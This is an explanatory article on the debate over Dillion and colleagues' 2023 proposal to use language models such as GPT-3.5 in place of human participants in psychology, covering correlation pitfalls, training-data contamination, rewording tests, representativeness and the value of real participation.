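# Critics of Danica Dillion's case for language models as research participants

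## What did Dillion and her colleagues propose in 2023?

The July 2023 issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* included *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a four-page article by Danica Dillion and Kurt Gray, psychologists at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and Niket Tandon and Yuling Gu of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. They asked whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could answer in place of human participants in psychology studies. They reported that the moral judgments of one such model, GPT-3.5, matched average human judgments very closely. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have since disputed what that match means and how researchers may use it.

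Psychologists want to know how people in general think and behave. They cannot ask everyone, so they give a sample of people the same questions or tasks and generalize from the answers. Even simple tasks cost money and can tire participants. For *Impression formation stimuli* (2022), Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues wanted ratings of 160 one-line descriptions of behavior. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and paid each about two dollars for 15 minutes. Pre-testing had suggested that participants tired after 40 statements, so each person rated only 40, which gave each statement 100 raters.

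That study was cheap. Other researchers spent $2,125 on an exploratory project with simulated participants, which are language models that answer in place of people. They estimated that the same work with people would have cost $375,000, according to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026). Some researchers also hope to reach people who are almost impossible to recruit at any price. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals to simulate elites, small minorities and people of the past.

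Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only a piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare this to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which more likely words occupy more sides. The probabilities come from training on vast amounts of human writing. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for example on human ratings of its answers. A psychologist can then type in a questionnaire item and treat the model's continuation as a reply.

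### The experiment

Dillion and her colleagues used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and moral scenarios from five published papers, including Mickelberg's. Each scenario briefly describes an act, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car, which participants rate from very immoral to very moral. All the scenarios already had average human ratings, which the team converted to a common scale from −4 to 4.

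The prompt began with an instruction to rate how unethical or ethical each action is. It then gave examples with their average human ratings: −3.78 for pushing an amputee in front of a train, 3.51 for donating a kidney to a colleague, and −0.01 for never having learned to ride a bicycle. A new scenario followed with its rating left blank, and the team counted the number GPT-3.5 produced as its judgment. The team took its examples from 16 of Mickelberg's statements, kept those out of the test, and collected ratings for the remaining 464 scenarios. The team did not retrain the model, and the examples only set the format and scale of its answers.

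GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Earlier language models had reached 0.79, and only on the coarser task of classifying acts as immoral or not. GPT-3.5 also did better than Delphi, a model trained specifically on crowdsourced moral judgments. The team checked whether GPT-3.5 had memorized the scenarios and concluded that memorization did not explain the result.

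In Mickelberg's data, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for every gender and age group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if one set of model ratings tracks the averages of both men and women that closely, then men and women largely agreed about these statements, and the model had little chance to go wrong about either group.

Nobody can now rerun the test on the same model, because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024. OpenAI had announced the schedule in *GPT-4 API general availability* and pointed its customers to a similarly trained successor.

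### What a correlation of averages shows and hides

Suppose people rate three acts at −3, 0 and 3 on average, and a model rates them at −4, 0 and 4. Both sets have a mean of zero, so there is no mean to subtract when calculating the correlation. The products of the paired scores add up to (−3)(−4) + (0)(0) + (3)(4) = 24. The squared scores add up to 18 for people and 32 for the model, and dividing 24 by √(18 × 32) gives r = 1. The correlation is perfect even though the model is more extreme than people about both acts that are not neutral.

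Stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the correlation r, so *Machine individuality* (2026), a paper on how language models rate words, can compare model ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

GPT-3.5 tended to give more extreme ratings than people did. People gave an average of −1.48 to cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him, and GPT-3.5 gave −3.99. For comforting a man whose wife had recently died, people gave 2.74 and GPT-3.5 gave 3.99, again near the end of the scale. A researcher who only needs to rank acts can tolerate this, but one who needs to know how large the differences are cannot. The same problem occurs with other models and outside moral scenarios. In 2026 Ashwini Ashokkumar of Harvard and her colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 American experiments on almost 120,000 people. As Steve Bickley of the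 Queensland University of Technology recounts, the model often ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice their real size. Anyone who planned a study from such a forecast would recruit far too few people, since detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many participants.

A wide range of acts also makes a high correlation easier to reach. For example, people might rate six acts at −3.5, −2.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, while a crude model that sorts acts only into bad, neutral and good rates them −3, −3, 0, 0, 3 and 3. The model's ratings would correlate with people's at 0.98, even though it can't tell which of two bad acts is worse. GPT-3.5 made finer distinctions, but it reused a handful of numbers. It gave −2.45 both to an affair with a best friend's wife, which people rated −3.40, and to forgetting a wedding anniversary, which people rated −0.76. Dillion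 and her colleagues present the continuous scale as an advance because most people think murder and lying are both immoral but murder is worse. A correlation of 0.95 is only modest evidence that GPT-3.5 can make such distinctions, because the acts range from torturing cats to donating blood.

Averaging also removes disagreement. Mickelberg and colleagues report a standard deviation for each statement, which measures how far individual ratings spread around the average. It was 0.68 for setting fire to a community hall, which nearly everyone rated alike, and 1.88 for pocketing the $50 in a lost wallet, which divided people. A single model rating per act cannot show this difference. Newer models do not obviously solve this problem. When Schröder and colleagues put 30 of the scenarios to GPT-4o-mini, its ratings for closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor had a standard deviation of 0.19,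 compared with 1.78 among people.

Averaging also raises the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones, because individual quirks cancel out over a hundred raters and leave steadier averages. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide, puts the ceiling on that correlation at the square root of the human ratings' reliability. Reliability here is roughly how well a second group of raters would reproduce the first group's averages, and a reliability of 0.8 caps the correlation at 0.89. A single human rater would usually match the group's averages less closely than GPT-3.5 did, so in that respect the model was more like a table of averages than a participant.

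GPT-3.5's ratings differed sharply from people's in some scenarios. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. For a coach celebrating with the winning opponents, the human average was −1.8 and GPT-3.5's rating was 2.45. GPT-3.5 also rated violence against enemies in war more harshly than people did. People gave a mildly approving 1.03 to wounding a fleeing enemy instead of killing him, while GPT-3.5 gave −2.45. Dillion and her colleagues suggest that such cases set intuitions against each other (loyalty to the team against good sportsmanship, direct harm against the protection of comrades) and that models may handle those conflicts badly. They suggest that most scenarios are easier because they can be judged by a few visible features, such as an intentional act, the damage it causes and a vulnerable victim.

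They offer this as a guess based on a few items, and it does not explain all the data. People disapproved of two first cousins marrying, at −2.7, while GPT-3.5's rating was exactly 0. Yet GPT-3.5 rated a family eating their dead pet dog at −3.99, though a victim is just as hard to find in that case.

### From a model's answers back to a human mind

Even a perfect match would leave open what a psychologist learns from it. Nobody observes a mind directly. Researchers study what people express, in words, behavior and judgments, and infer the rest. Dillion and colleagues drew a diagram that extends this picture to models. Human minds produce human expression, human expression trains the model, and the model's "mind" (the quotation marks are theirs) produces expressions of its own. Researchers can collect material by four routes:

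| | Answers to a researcher's scenario or test | Text that arises in other settings |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Route 1: participants rate moral scenarios | Route 2: posts on social media |
| **Language model** | Route 3: GPT-3.5 rates moral scenarios | Route 4: large collections of AI-written text |

The experiment followed Route 3 and compared its results with those of Route 1. A Route 1 study relies on one inference, from what people express to what they think. Route 3 requires three inferences, from the model's answer to whatever inside the model produced it, from there to the writing that shaped the model, and from the writing to the minds of the people who wrote it. A high correlation shows that the model's answers agree with people's answers, but it doesn't test any of these inferences.

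Dillion and her colleagues regard the workings of GPT-3.5, which has over 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as too complex to explain easily. They are open about this, the weakest point in their case, and base their argument for using the model as a stand-in on its performance. Where its expressions have matched human ones, they may serve as a proxy, and researchers have to find out domain by domain how far the match extends.

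### Where a model might serve

The article advises on the topics, tasks, samples and stages of research for which a model might be useful. It suggests topics where people's judgments are driven by explicit features of a situation. In studies of morality, such a feature might be whether an act was intentional. In studies of how people attribute minds to others, it might be whether the target is a human or some kind of animal, and in economic games it might be a clear table of payoffs.

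Dillion and her colleagues consider language models suited to long, dull tasks. Mickelberg's participants tired after 40 statements, whereas a model can go through hundreds without tiring and needs little incentive to answer reliably. They consider models poorly suited to tasks that depend on behavior, such as studies of littering, gestures, crowd dynamics and intimacy in relationships. They add that another team had used a language model to replicate the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter orders participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. However, the model in such a study produces only a written account of what someone would do. Dillion and her colleagues expect models to be most accurate about Western English speakers in general, and they count any one model as a single participant.

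The advice on research stages matters most for the later dispute, because it contains the uses that the authors actually recommend:

- Refining hypotheses. Researchers could run dozens of half-formed ideas past a model and develop the promising ones.
- Item piloting, which means trying out questions before a study to see whether they behave as intended, for instance whether a set of items forms a reliable scale.
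- Corroborating human data. Once people have answered, a model's answers could serve as an additional check on whether the finding is robust.

All of these supplement human data, which researchers still collect after or alongside the model's answers. Replacement would mean using model answers without testing any people. Supporters have continued to start with modest uses. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that simulations could already be used for pilot and exploratory studies, but acknowledged that few social scientists had adopted them.

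The moral-scenario experiment supports some of the recommended uses better than others. It comes closest to testing item piloting. Someone who needs twenty mildly immoral acts for a study could use GPT-3.5 to draw up a shortlist, allowing for its exaggerations. Refining a hypothesis usually requires knowing whether people will respond differently under two conditions, which the experiment did not measure. Ashokkumar's comparison is better evidence on that point. Corroboration has the weakest support, because model output that matches a finding is evidence for it only if the output could have differed, and that depends on the text the model was trained on.

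Dillion and her colleagues hedged these claims. They call their result "just one anecdote" and take no strong view on how far models make humanlike judgments, moral or otherwise. They think models will probably never fully replace human participants, who are "safe for now". Their title, however, is a question about replacement, and critics have often responded to that question. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding, William D'Alessandro, N. G. Laskowski and Robert Long, rejects a claim that the 2023 article did not make. Gray was more open to replacement in the press, asking in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) whether one needs to question people at all if GPT gives the same answers.

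Dillion and her colleagues also recommend that researchers take a broadly Bayesian view, treating each result as a reason to revise a prior probability. They say data from models should revise it only slightly, because a model's output is hard to interpret and can be plausible but wrong. For example, if a researcher gives a hypothesis an even chance, and judges a favorable result from a model to be one and a half times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the probability should rise from 50 to 60 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since the article gives no figure for the adjustment and no method for calculating it.

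## Did the model judge the scenarios or repeat what it had read?

GPT-3.5 learned from a vast body of text that OpenAI has not disclosed. That text may include the papers behind the 464 scenarios, and some of those papers, including Mickelberg's, also report the average ratings. The presence of a study's materials or results in a model's training text is called training-data contamination, and it can produce a high correlation without any ability to judge. A program that only stored the 464 scenarios and their average ratings would score a correlation of 1 on this test but could not rate a new scenario.

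GPT-3.5 may have reached its 0.95 correlation with human ratings by recalling those ratings. It may instead have relied on familiar wording. People have written a great deal condemning cruelty to animals, so a model trained on that writing can rate a sentence about whipping a pony harshly regardless of what else the sentence contains. Or it may have generalized by meaning, so that its rating depended on who did what to whom, and why. The mix could also vary between scenarios. Psychologists usually want to ask about scenarios that nobody has rated yet, and recall can't help with those. Familiar wording helps as long as the new scenario describes an act in the usual way. Only generalization by meaning would also work when one unusual word changes how wrong the act is.

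### What the leakage checks exclude

Dillion and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 was recalling the scenarios by giving it the opening words of one and letting it finish. One of Mickelberg's statements describes someone who saves a man by jumping in front of an oncoming car and pushing him out of the way. Given only the first half, GPT-3.5 added that this was an incredibly heroic act. They published five such completions, and none matched the original. They also argued that the handful of examples in the prompt could not have revealed hundreds of other answers, and that the human ratings, once converted to a scale from −4 to 4, probably did not exist online in that form.

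Five completions are too few to rule out memorization. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists, ran the same kind of test on 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was given the first half of each description and completed 344 of them exactly. If GPT-3.5 had memorized moral scenarios at that rate, a test of five random scenarios would have missed it 84 percent of the time. Ludwig and his co-authors add that a model can benefit from training on a text it cannot reproduce, so a failed completion does not prove that the text was absent from its training data.

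The argument about the scale is also weak. A correlation doesn't depend on the scale, so a model that recalled the original ratings, or only their order, could have done just as well once the examples had shown it which numbers to use.

GPT-3.5's mistakes are better evidence against recall. A model that had memorized the average ratings would not have given −2.45 to both adultery and a forgotten anniversary. Mickelberg's statements appeared in June 2022, and the correlation was above 0.93 for every group of raters in that set. If OpenAI had finished collecting its training text by then, GPT-3.5 cannot have learned those ratings from the paper. Simple recall of ratings therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result. But the checks cannot show whether the model relied on familiar wording or on meaning, because in either case it would fail to complete the sentences and still rate them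 well.

### One changed letter

Schröder and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether the model was judging the scenarios or repeating what it had read. They expected a model trained on text to treat similar wording alike, even when the meanings differ. They took 30 of Dillion's scenarios, put them all into the same "Person X" format, and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. In one case, changing a single letter turned cutting the beard off a local elder "to shame him" into cutting it off "to shave him".

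They recruited 400 Americans through Prolific and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, chosen at random, on a scale from −4 to 4. They told participants that some behaviors would seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors. Four models received the same instructions, along with rated examples like those Dillion's team had used, and answered ten times each. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini; Llama-3.1 70b, whose parameters anyone can download; and Centaur, a version of Llama that Marcel Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments to make it answer as participants do.

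People rated shaming the elder at −2.94 and shaving him at 0.48, close to neutral. GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.90 and −3.82. Changing the letter moved the human average by 3.42 points and the model's by 0.08.

| Original and reworded act | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
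| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut on / running on the marathon course to win | −2.51 | 1.22 | −3.80 | −3.90 |
| Closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbor / mosquito gets in | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

Across the 30 pairs, the human average crossed from one side of neutral to the other eight times. GPT-4o-mini's never did. All four models matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, which confirms Dillion's finding, and much less well on the reworded ones:

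| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The evidence is strongest for the two OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. The correlations for Llama and Centaur were 0.80 and 0.83, and neither differed significantly from the human figure after correction for multiple tests. Schröder and colleagues then predicted each reworded rating from the original one, and found that separate regression lines for people and for each of these two models fitted the data better than a shared line.

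Centaur's result casts some doubt on the idea that more psychological data will solve the problem. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as able to simulate behavior in any experiment that can be described in words, but here it did no better than the Llama model it was built from.

### How much the rewordings prove

The correlations fell partly because of the choice of scenarios. Average human ratings ranged from −3.49 to 3.40 for the original scenarios but only from −1.87 to 3.01 for the reworded ones, and a high correlation is harder to reach over a narrower range. People also disagreed more about the reworded acts. Ratings of releasing rightfully convicted prisoners, for example, had a standard deviation of 2.93, which is very large on this scale. With roughly 187 raters per version, the human average should still be accurate to within about 0.4 points. Neither the narrower range nor the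 greater disagreement explains why GPT-4o-mini's own ratings barely changed.

The researchers used only thirty pairs and chose them to expose this particular weakness, so the correlation of about 0.5 doesn't estimate how a model would do on an ordinary questionnaire, which is unlikely to mention elderly mosquitoes or a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth. Some participants, like the model, may also have missed the changed words, since they gave a fairly warm rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. Still, the marathon and prisoner items are ordinary enough that a psychologist might well write either one.

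The experiment also doesn't show that the models had memorized anything. A model whose training data didn't include the sentence about the elder could still give it a low rating because of the words "cut the beard off". GPT-4o-mini did respond to meaning to some extent, since its rating rose by more than two points when the traps were for rats instead of cats. The results fit a model that relies heavily on familiar wording and partly on meaning.

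Similar failures have turned up outside morality. Schröder and colleagues cite tests of whether models can track what a person knows. Language models had done about as well as nine-year-olds on the standard stories, but later work found that they overlooked small changes, such as making a container transparent so the character could see inside. Changes that shouldn't matter can also affect models' answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites findings that the formatting of a prompt can alter the answers dramatically. It also cites a more hopeful result from Lutz and colleagues, who got some models to approximate the spread of human answers by designing the prompts carefully.

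All four models were old by late 2026, and GPT-4o-mini was a small one even when it was new. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 30 pairs on the models of 2026, and much stronger models may well pass. Related work gives reasons not to assume it:

- *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested how context changes the moral choices of 22 models, and found that switching on step-by-step reasoning made only a marginal difference.
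- According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a large study found that the training that makes a model a helpful assistant also makes it worse at imitating people, and that the effect has grown with each generation.
- *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with people on judgments of whistleblowers. The models broadly reproduced some of the patterns in the outcomes, but they attributed kinder and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers than people did.

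The whistleblower study suggests that a new model could pass a test of final ratings and still get there differently from people.

### Predicting experiments that nobody had published

The best evidence against contamination as the full explanation comes from the 70 American survey experiments that Ashokkumar and her colleagues used to test GPT-4. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of hypothetical Americans, some of whom had seen a given message and some who had not. The difference between the two groups' average answers was the predicted effect. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashokkumar and others circulated an early version of the study, which reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects.

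The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Its predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff, the date when its training text is supposed to end. If that date is right, GPT-4 cannot have recalled those results. In a further 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

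Since GPT-4 could predict how people's answers would differ between two conditions, it must respond to changes in text less rigidly than GPT-4o-mini did to the shaved elder. But an experimental message usually differs from its alternative by much more than one letter. An unpublished study may also test a familiar idea. A model that had read decades of research on persuasion could predict the next study of the same kind without having seen it. That would be useful to someone planning such a study, but less useful for predicting an effect that nobody had thought of.

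Models seem to have more trouble when the effect of one feature depends on another. The whistleblower paper cites a comparison across 156 psychology and management experiments, in which models reproduced simple effects more reliably than these interactions. The prisoner scenario involves such an interaction, because whether it is good to campaign for someone's release depends on whether the conviction was right.

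Fine-tuning may help models predict responses in experiments they were not trained on. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and trained an open model on some of them. In the studies left out of that training, the model's predictions came 36 percent closer to the distribution of human responses. That is more encouraging than Centaur's performance on the rewordings. However, all 210 experiments were openly available, so the original model's training data may have included descriptions of the held-out studies.

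### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig and colleagues give an exact condition for when success on old texts is evidence about new ones. They compare the probability that a text was in the training data, given that the researcher picked it for the test, with the probability regardless of whether the researcher picked it. If the two are equal, the measured error is a fair guide. If the first is higher and the model does better on texts from its training data, the test overstates the model's performance. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a hidden factor influences both things a researcher is comparing.

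For example, suppose a model's ratings are off by 0.2 points on scenarios it has read and by 1.5 points on others. Suppose it has read 80 percent of the scenarios in psychology journals but only 10 percent of all the scenarios a psychologist might write. A test on journal scenarios would show an average error of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.46 points. The average error across all scenarios would be 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.37 points, about three times as large. These figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can supply the real ones for GPT-3.5.

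In her blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman lists this condition as one of two that researchers must meet before they directly substitute model answers for human ones. The other is that the model's errors must not distort the particular quantity the study estimates. Researchers can check for this distortion and correct it only if they have some human data.

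A researcher can design a study to meet the no-leakage condition. One way is to use a model whose parameters are public and fixed, and test it only on material written after their release. Another is to use confidential documents that were never online. Drawing a random sample from a complete, known collection also works, though the result then applies only to that collection. Telling the model to disregard what it learned after a certain date does not work. When Ludwig and colleagues tried this with the congressional bills, GPT-4o still completed 330 of them exactly, compared with 344 without the instruction. For financial headlines, the number of exact completions rose from 60 to 73.

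*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* offers a partial substitute by comparing versions of a model from before and after the results appeared. The paper compares Claude 3 Haiku, with a training cutoff of August 2023, with later versions with cutoffs in July 2024 and July 2025. If the models were recalling the results, the later versions should make smaller errors. But later versions are usually better in other ways, so an improvement would not by itself prove contamination.

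Closed models, which users can reach only through a company's website or programming interface, make all of this harder. The companies do not disclose the training data and may continue to fine-tune a model after release, and researchers have questioned the cutoff dates the companies state. Researchers can also expose test questions to a company by running them on its models. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that 263 benchmarks may have reached OpenAI this way. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds that a closed product may combine the model with hidden instructions, filters and web search. With web search, a system could look up a published rating that the model had never learned.

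Dillion's scenarios are no longer a reliable test for new models, which may have seen the ratings in training. Her team put the scenarios online with the human and GPT-3.5 ratings, on a scale that the team had said was probably nowhere on the internet. Schröder and colleagues also published their 30 pairs with the average human ratings. Testing whether a 2026 model can distinguish scenarios that are worded alike but differ in meaning, such as those about shaving and shaming, will require new pairs that stay offline until the test is over.

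## Whom does a model speak for, and what is lost without people?

A language model resembles some people more than others. Psychology and neighboring fields have long concentrated on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 preprint by Princeton psychologist M. J. Crockett and Yale anthropologist Lisa Messeri, *Should large language models replace human participants?*, for the point that the text models learn from reflects and reinforces that focus. A psychologist who replaces participants with a model is therefore likely to get responses that represent the same groups.

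Better training data could in principle fix this, but Crockett and Messeri's later work is mostly about problems that it would not fix. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes four roles that scientists imagine for AI. One is the "Surrogate", which generates data that are hard or expensive to collect, including the answers of human participants. Dillion's article is one of their examples. Messeri said in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* that claims about replacing human subjects had convinced them to write the paper. *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (Crockett and Messeri, 2025), published in the same journal as Dillion's article, argues that surrogates could narrow research while making its findings look more general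 than they are.

These works combine two objections. The first is that models represent some groups better than others and understate the differences between people. The second, which would apply even if a model represented everyone perfectly, is that psychology studies people, that taking part in research is valuable in itself, and that easy simulation leads researchers to favor questions it can handle.

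### Who is missing

Dillion and her colleagues had already conceded that models cannot reproduce the judgments of people whose cultures are missing from the training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Even within the United States, they added, most models failed to capture the views of people over 65 and the highly religious. They drew on a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which compared models' answers with American opinion polls. In that study, GPT models leaned toward the views of liberal, well-paid and highly educated people, while some models without fine-tuning on human feedback were closer to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. Two versions of the same model may therefore represent different people, depending partly on what developers do after the initial training.

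The subgroup correlations in Dillion's experiment say little about any of this, because Mickelberg recruited all the raters in the United States.

In their 2023 preprint *Which humans?*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers with data from many countries and found that the model resembled people less the further their culture was from WEIRD societies. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in how well the model matched different populations. Developers have since replaced the models that Atari's team tested, so the figure describes only older models. Anyone who wants to simulate people outside the West in 2026 has to measure the gap again for the model they plan to use.

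### One answer for many people

Dillion and her colleagues thought perhaps the most important limitation was that any given model "can act as only a single participant", because models learn from many people but tend to reduce those people's judgments to one typical opinion.

Suppose 60 percent of a population rates an act at 2 and the other 40 percent rates it at −2. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 1.96. A model that always gives the most common answer will rate the act at 2 every time, with a standard deviation of zero. Asking it a thousand times adds no new participants and only makes the researcher more confident in a number that is wrong as an average and hides the split. Adding more of the minority's writing to the training data would not be enough to fix this, because the model would also have to give the minority's answer about as often as people do.

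Researchers try to get around the problem with "silicon sampling", asking a model to answer as a person of a certain age, gender or political party. Dillion and her colleagues mention the technique and warn that models may still match some groups better than others. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) lists a related danger, "essentializing identities", or treating a label such as "elderly" or "Black" as if it determined what a person thinks.

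The largest test so far gives little support to silicon sampling as a way of imitating individuals. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, the study behind The Decoder's report, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, with almost 26 million responses. They scored each model by the probability it had given to each participant's actual response. If a participant pressed the E key and the model had given that key a probability of 0.8, the penalty is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. With a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. A lower average penalty means a closer match to people.

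Binz and his colleagues then put a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where they had them. This made almost no difference. The change, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and by convention even 0.2 counts as small. The details didn't help even in studies of development, where behavior is known to vary with age.

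This result is evidence against the idea that a paragraph of biography can make one model respond like many different participants. Age and nationality are weak predictors of which key someone will press next, and the earlier answers in the transcript may already give the model more information. The result does not rule out simulating a group's average answer, which earlier studies had done with some success.

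Binz and his colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants that developers build from them. In almost every direct comparison, the assistant predicted people less well:

| Comparison with the base model | Loss of fit to human behavior (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Models trained to follow instructions, on average | 0.11 |
| Models trained to reason step by step, on average | 0.14 |
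| Models trained to process images, on average | 0.07 |
| Instruction-following version of Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-following version of Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-following version of Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small, but they matter because most studies of simulated participants use assistants, and because the gap grew with each generation of Qwen models, even as the base models improved. The loss was largest in reasoning and language tasks. Binz and his colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts and biases, which a base model learns from their writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. The psychologist Igor Grossmann had pointed to a similar conflict in 2023. According to Axios, he wrote that engineers try to remove bias so that models represent "the world that should be". That goal conflicts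 with psychologists' usual aim of learning about the world as it is.

The loss is not inevitable. Centaur, which Binz's team fine-tuned on human responses, predicted people better on experiments outside its training data (d = 0.28). It did no better than Llama on Schröder's rewordings, but those were a deliberately harder test than these ordinary experiments. Neither study updates Atari's finding, because neither compares how well the models match people in different countries.

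### Human samples are narrow too

Most human studies in psychology also lack representative samples, so it would be unfair to reject a model for being unrepresentative. Asked about bias in models, Grossmann told Axios that "these are questions for any social science study". He is right, and Mickelberg's 400 Americans don't represent the Hadza any better than GPT-3.5 does.

This reply answers only the objection about representation, and only in part. A researcher who has tested too many young Americans knows it and can recruit other people, but nobody outside OpenAI can list the people whose writing shaped GPT-3.5. Human samples and models may also share the same gaps. If both leave out religious people over 65, their agreement does not show that a finding holds for that group, though it may look like confirmation. Crockett and Messeri's phrase "illusions of generalizability" describes this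 kind of mistake, in which researchers believe their findings apply more widely than they do.

Models often have the least information about the groups that researchers most want to simulate. Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for replacing participants: 13 papers or technical reports and three commercial products. Eight cited greater diversity as a benefit, and one suggested simulating "vulnerable populations". *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), a study of researchers who simulated participants for qualitative work, warns that such simulations often distort or oversimplify the simulated groups and displace their voices.

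### What participants bring besides answers

Agnew and colleagues argue that something would still be missing even if a model reproduced the full spread of answers in every group on earth. They say better technology might remove practical obstacles such as invented answers, attitudes frozen at the time of training, weak coverage of minority opinions, and the lack of reaction times and facial expressions. But it would not resolve deeper conflicts with the purposes of research, which concern representation, inclusion and understanding.

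They follow a tradition in political theory in which representing people means acting in their interest and responding to them, so a sample that resembles the population is not enough. They take inclusion to mean that participants have some power over the work, an idea from Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that real participation in public planning has to redistribute power to people who lack it. People who take part in a study can refuse, withdraw, complain, or report an unethical experiment to a regulator or a journalist, but people who are only simulated can do none of these things and may never learn that the study happened.

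The argument is strongest where a study's results will affect the people it is about, as when a company designs a product for disabled users. It is weaker for the kind of research Dillion and her colleagues discussed. A Prolific worker who rates 40 statements for two dollars has almost no say over the study, and Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers call participation is shallow. Even so, that worker can quit, and Agnew and colleagues want psychologists to share more power with participants than they do now. They would therefore not accept current practice as the standard.

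Simulation can spare people from harm, a benefit that the practical obstacles do not undermine. Six of the 16 proposals mention this, and one gives the example of experiments on what to say to a person who is suicidal. Nobody should test bad advice on someone in that state. But a simulation only predicts how such a person would react, and a wrong prediction could lead to a death, so it could at most help researchers decide what to study more carefully.

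The argument about understanding concerns how a psychologist infers what a person thinks from their response. Agnew and colleagues imagine a researcher who shows people two website designs and asks which they prefer on a scale from one to seven. The researcher takes a click on "two" as a sign of a preference partly because they know what it is like to prefer something and click on it. Agnew and colleagues then imagine that an alien nudges the mouse and registers a two. The data look the same as a person's, but the researcher has no reason to think that the alien prefers anything. Agnew and colleagues call what is missing intersubjectivity, or "the possibility of trading places".

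They do not think a language model is as foreign as the alien, since it learned from human writing. Models tend to choose the first option in a list, for example, and a researcher might reasonably suspect that shoppers do too. A psychologist could use a model to forecast what shoppers will click without believing that the model prefers anything. The argument therefore counts against treating a model's answer as evidence of an experience, but much less against using the model to predict behavior.

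### A table of the tides

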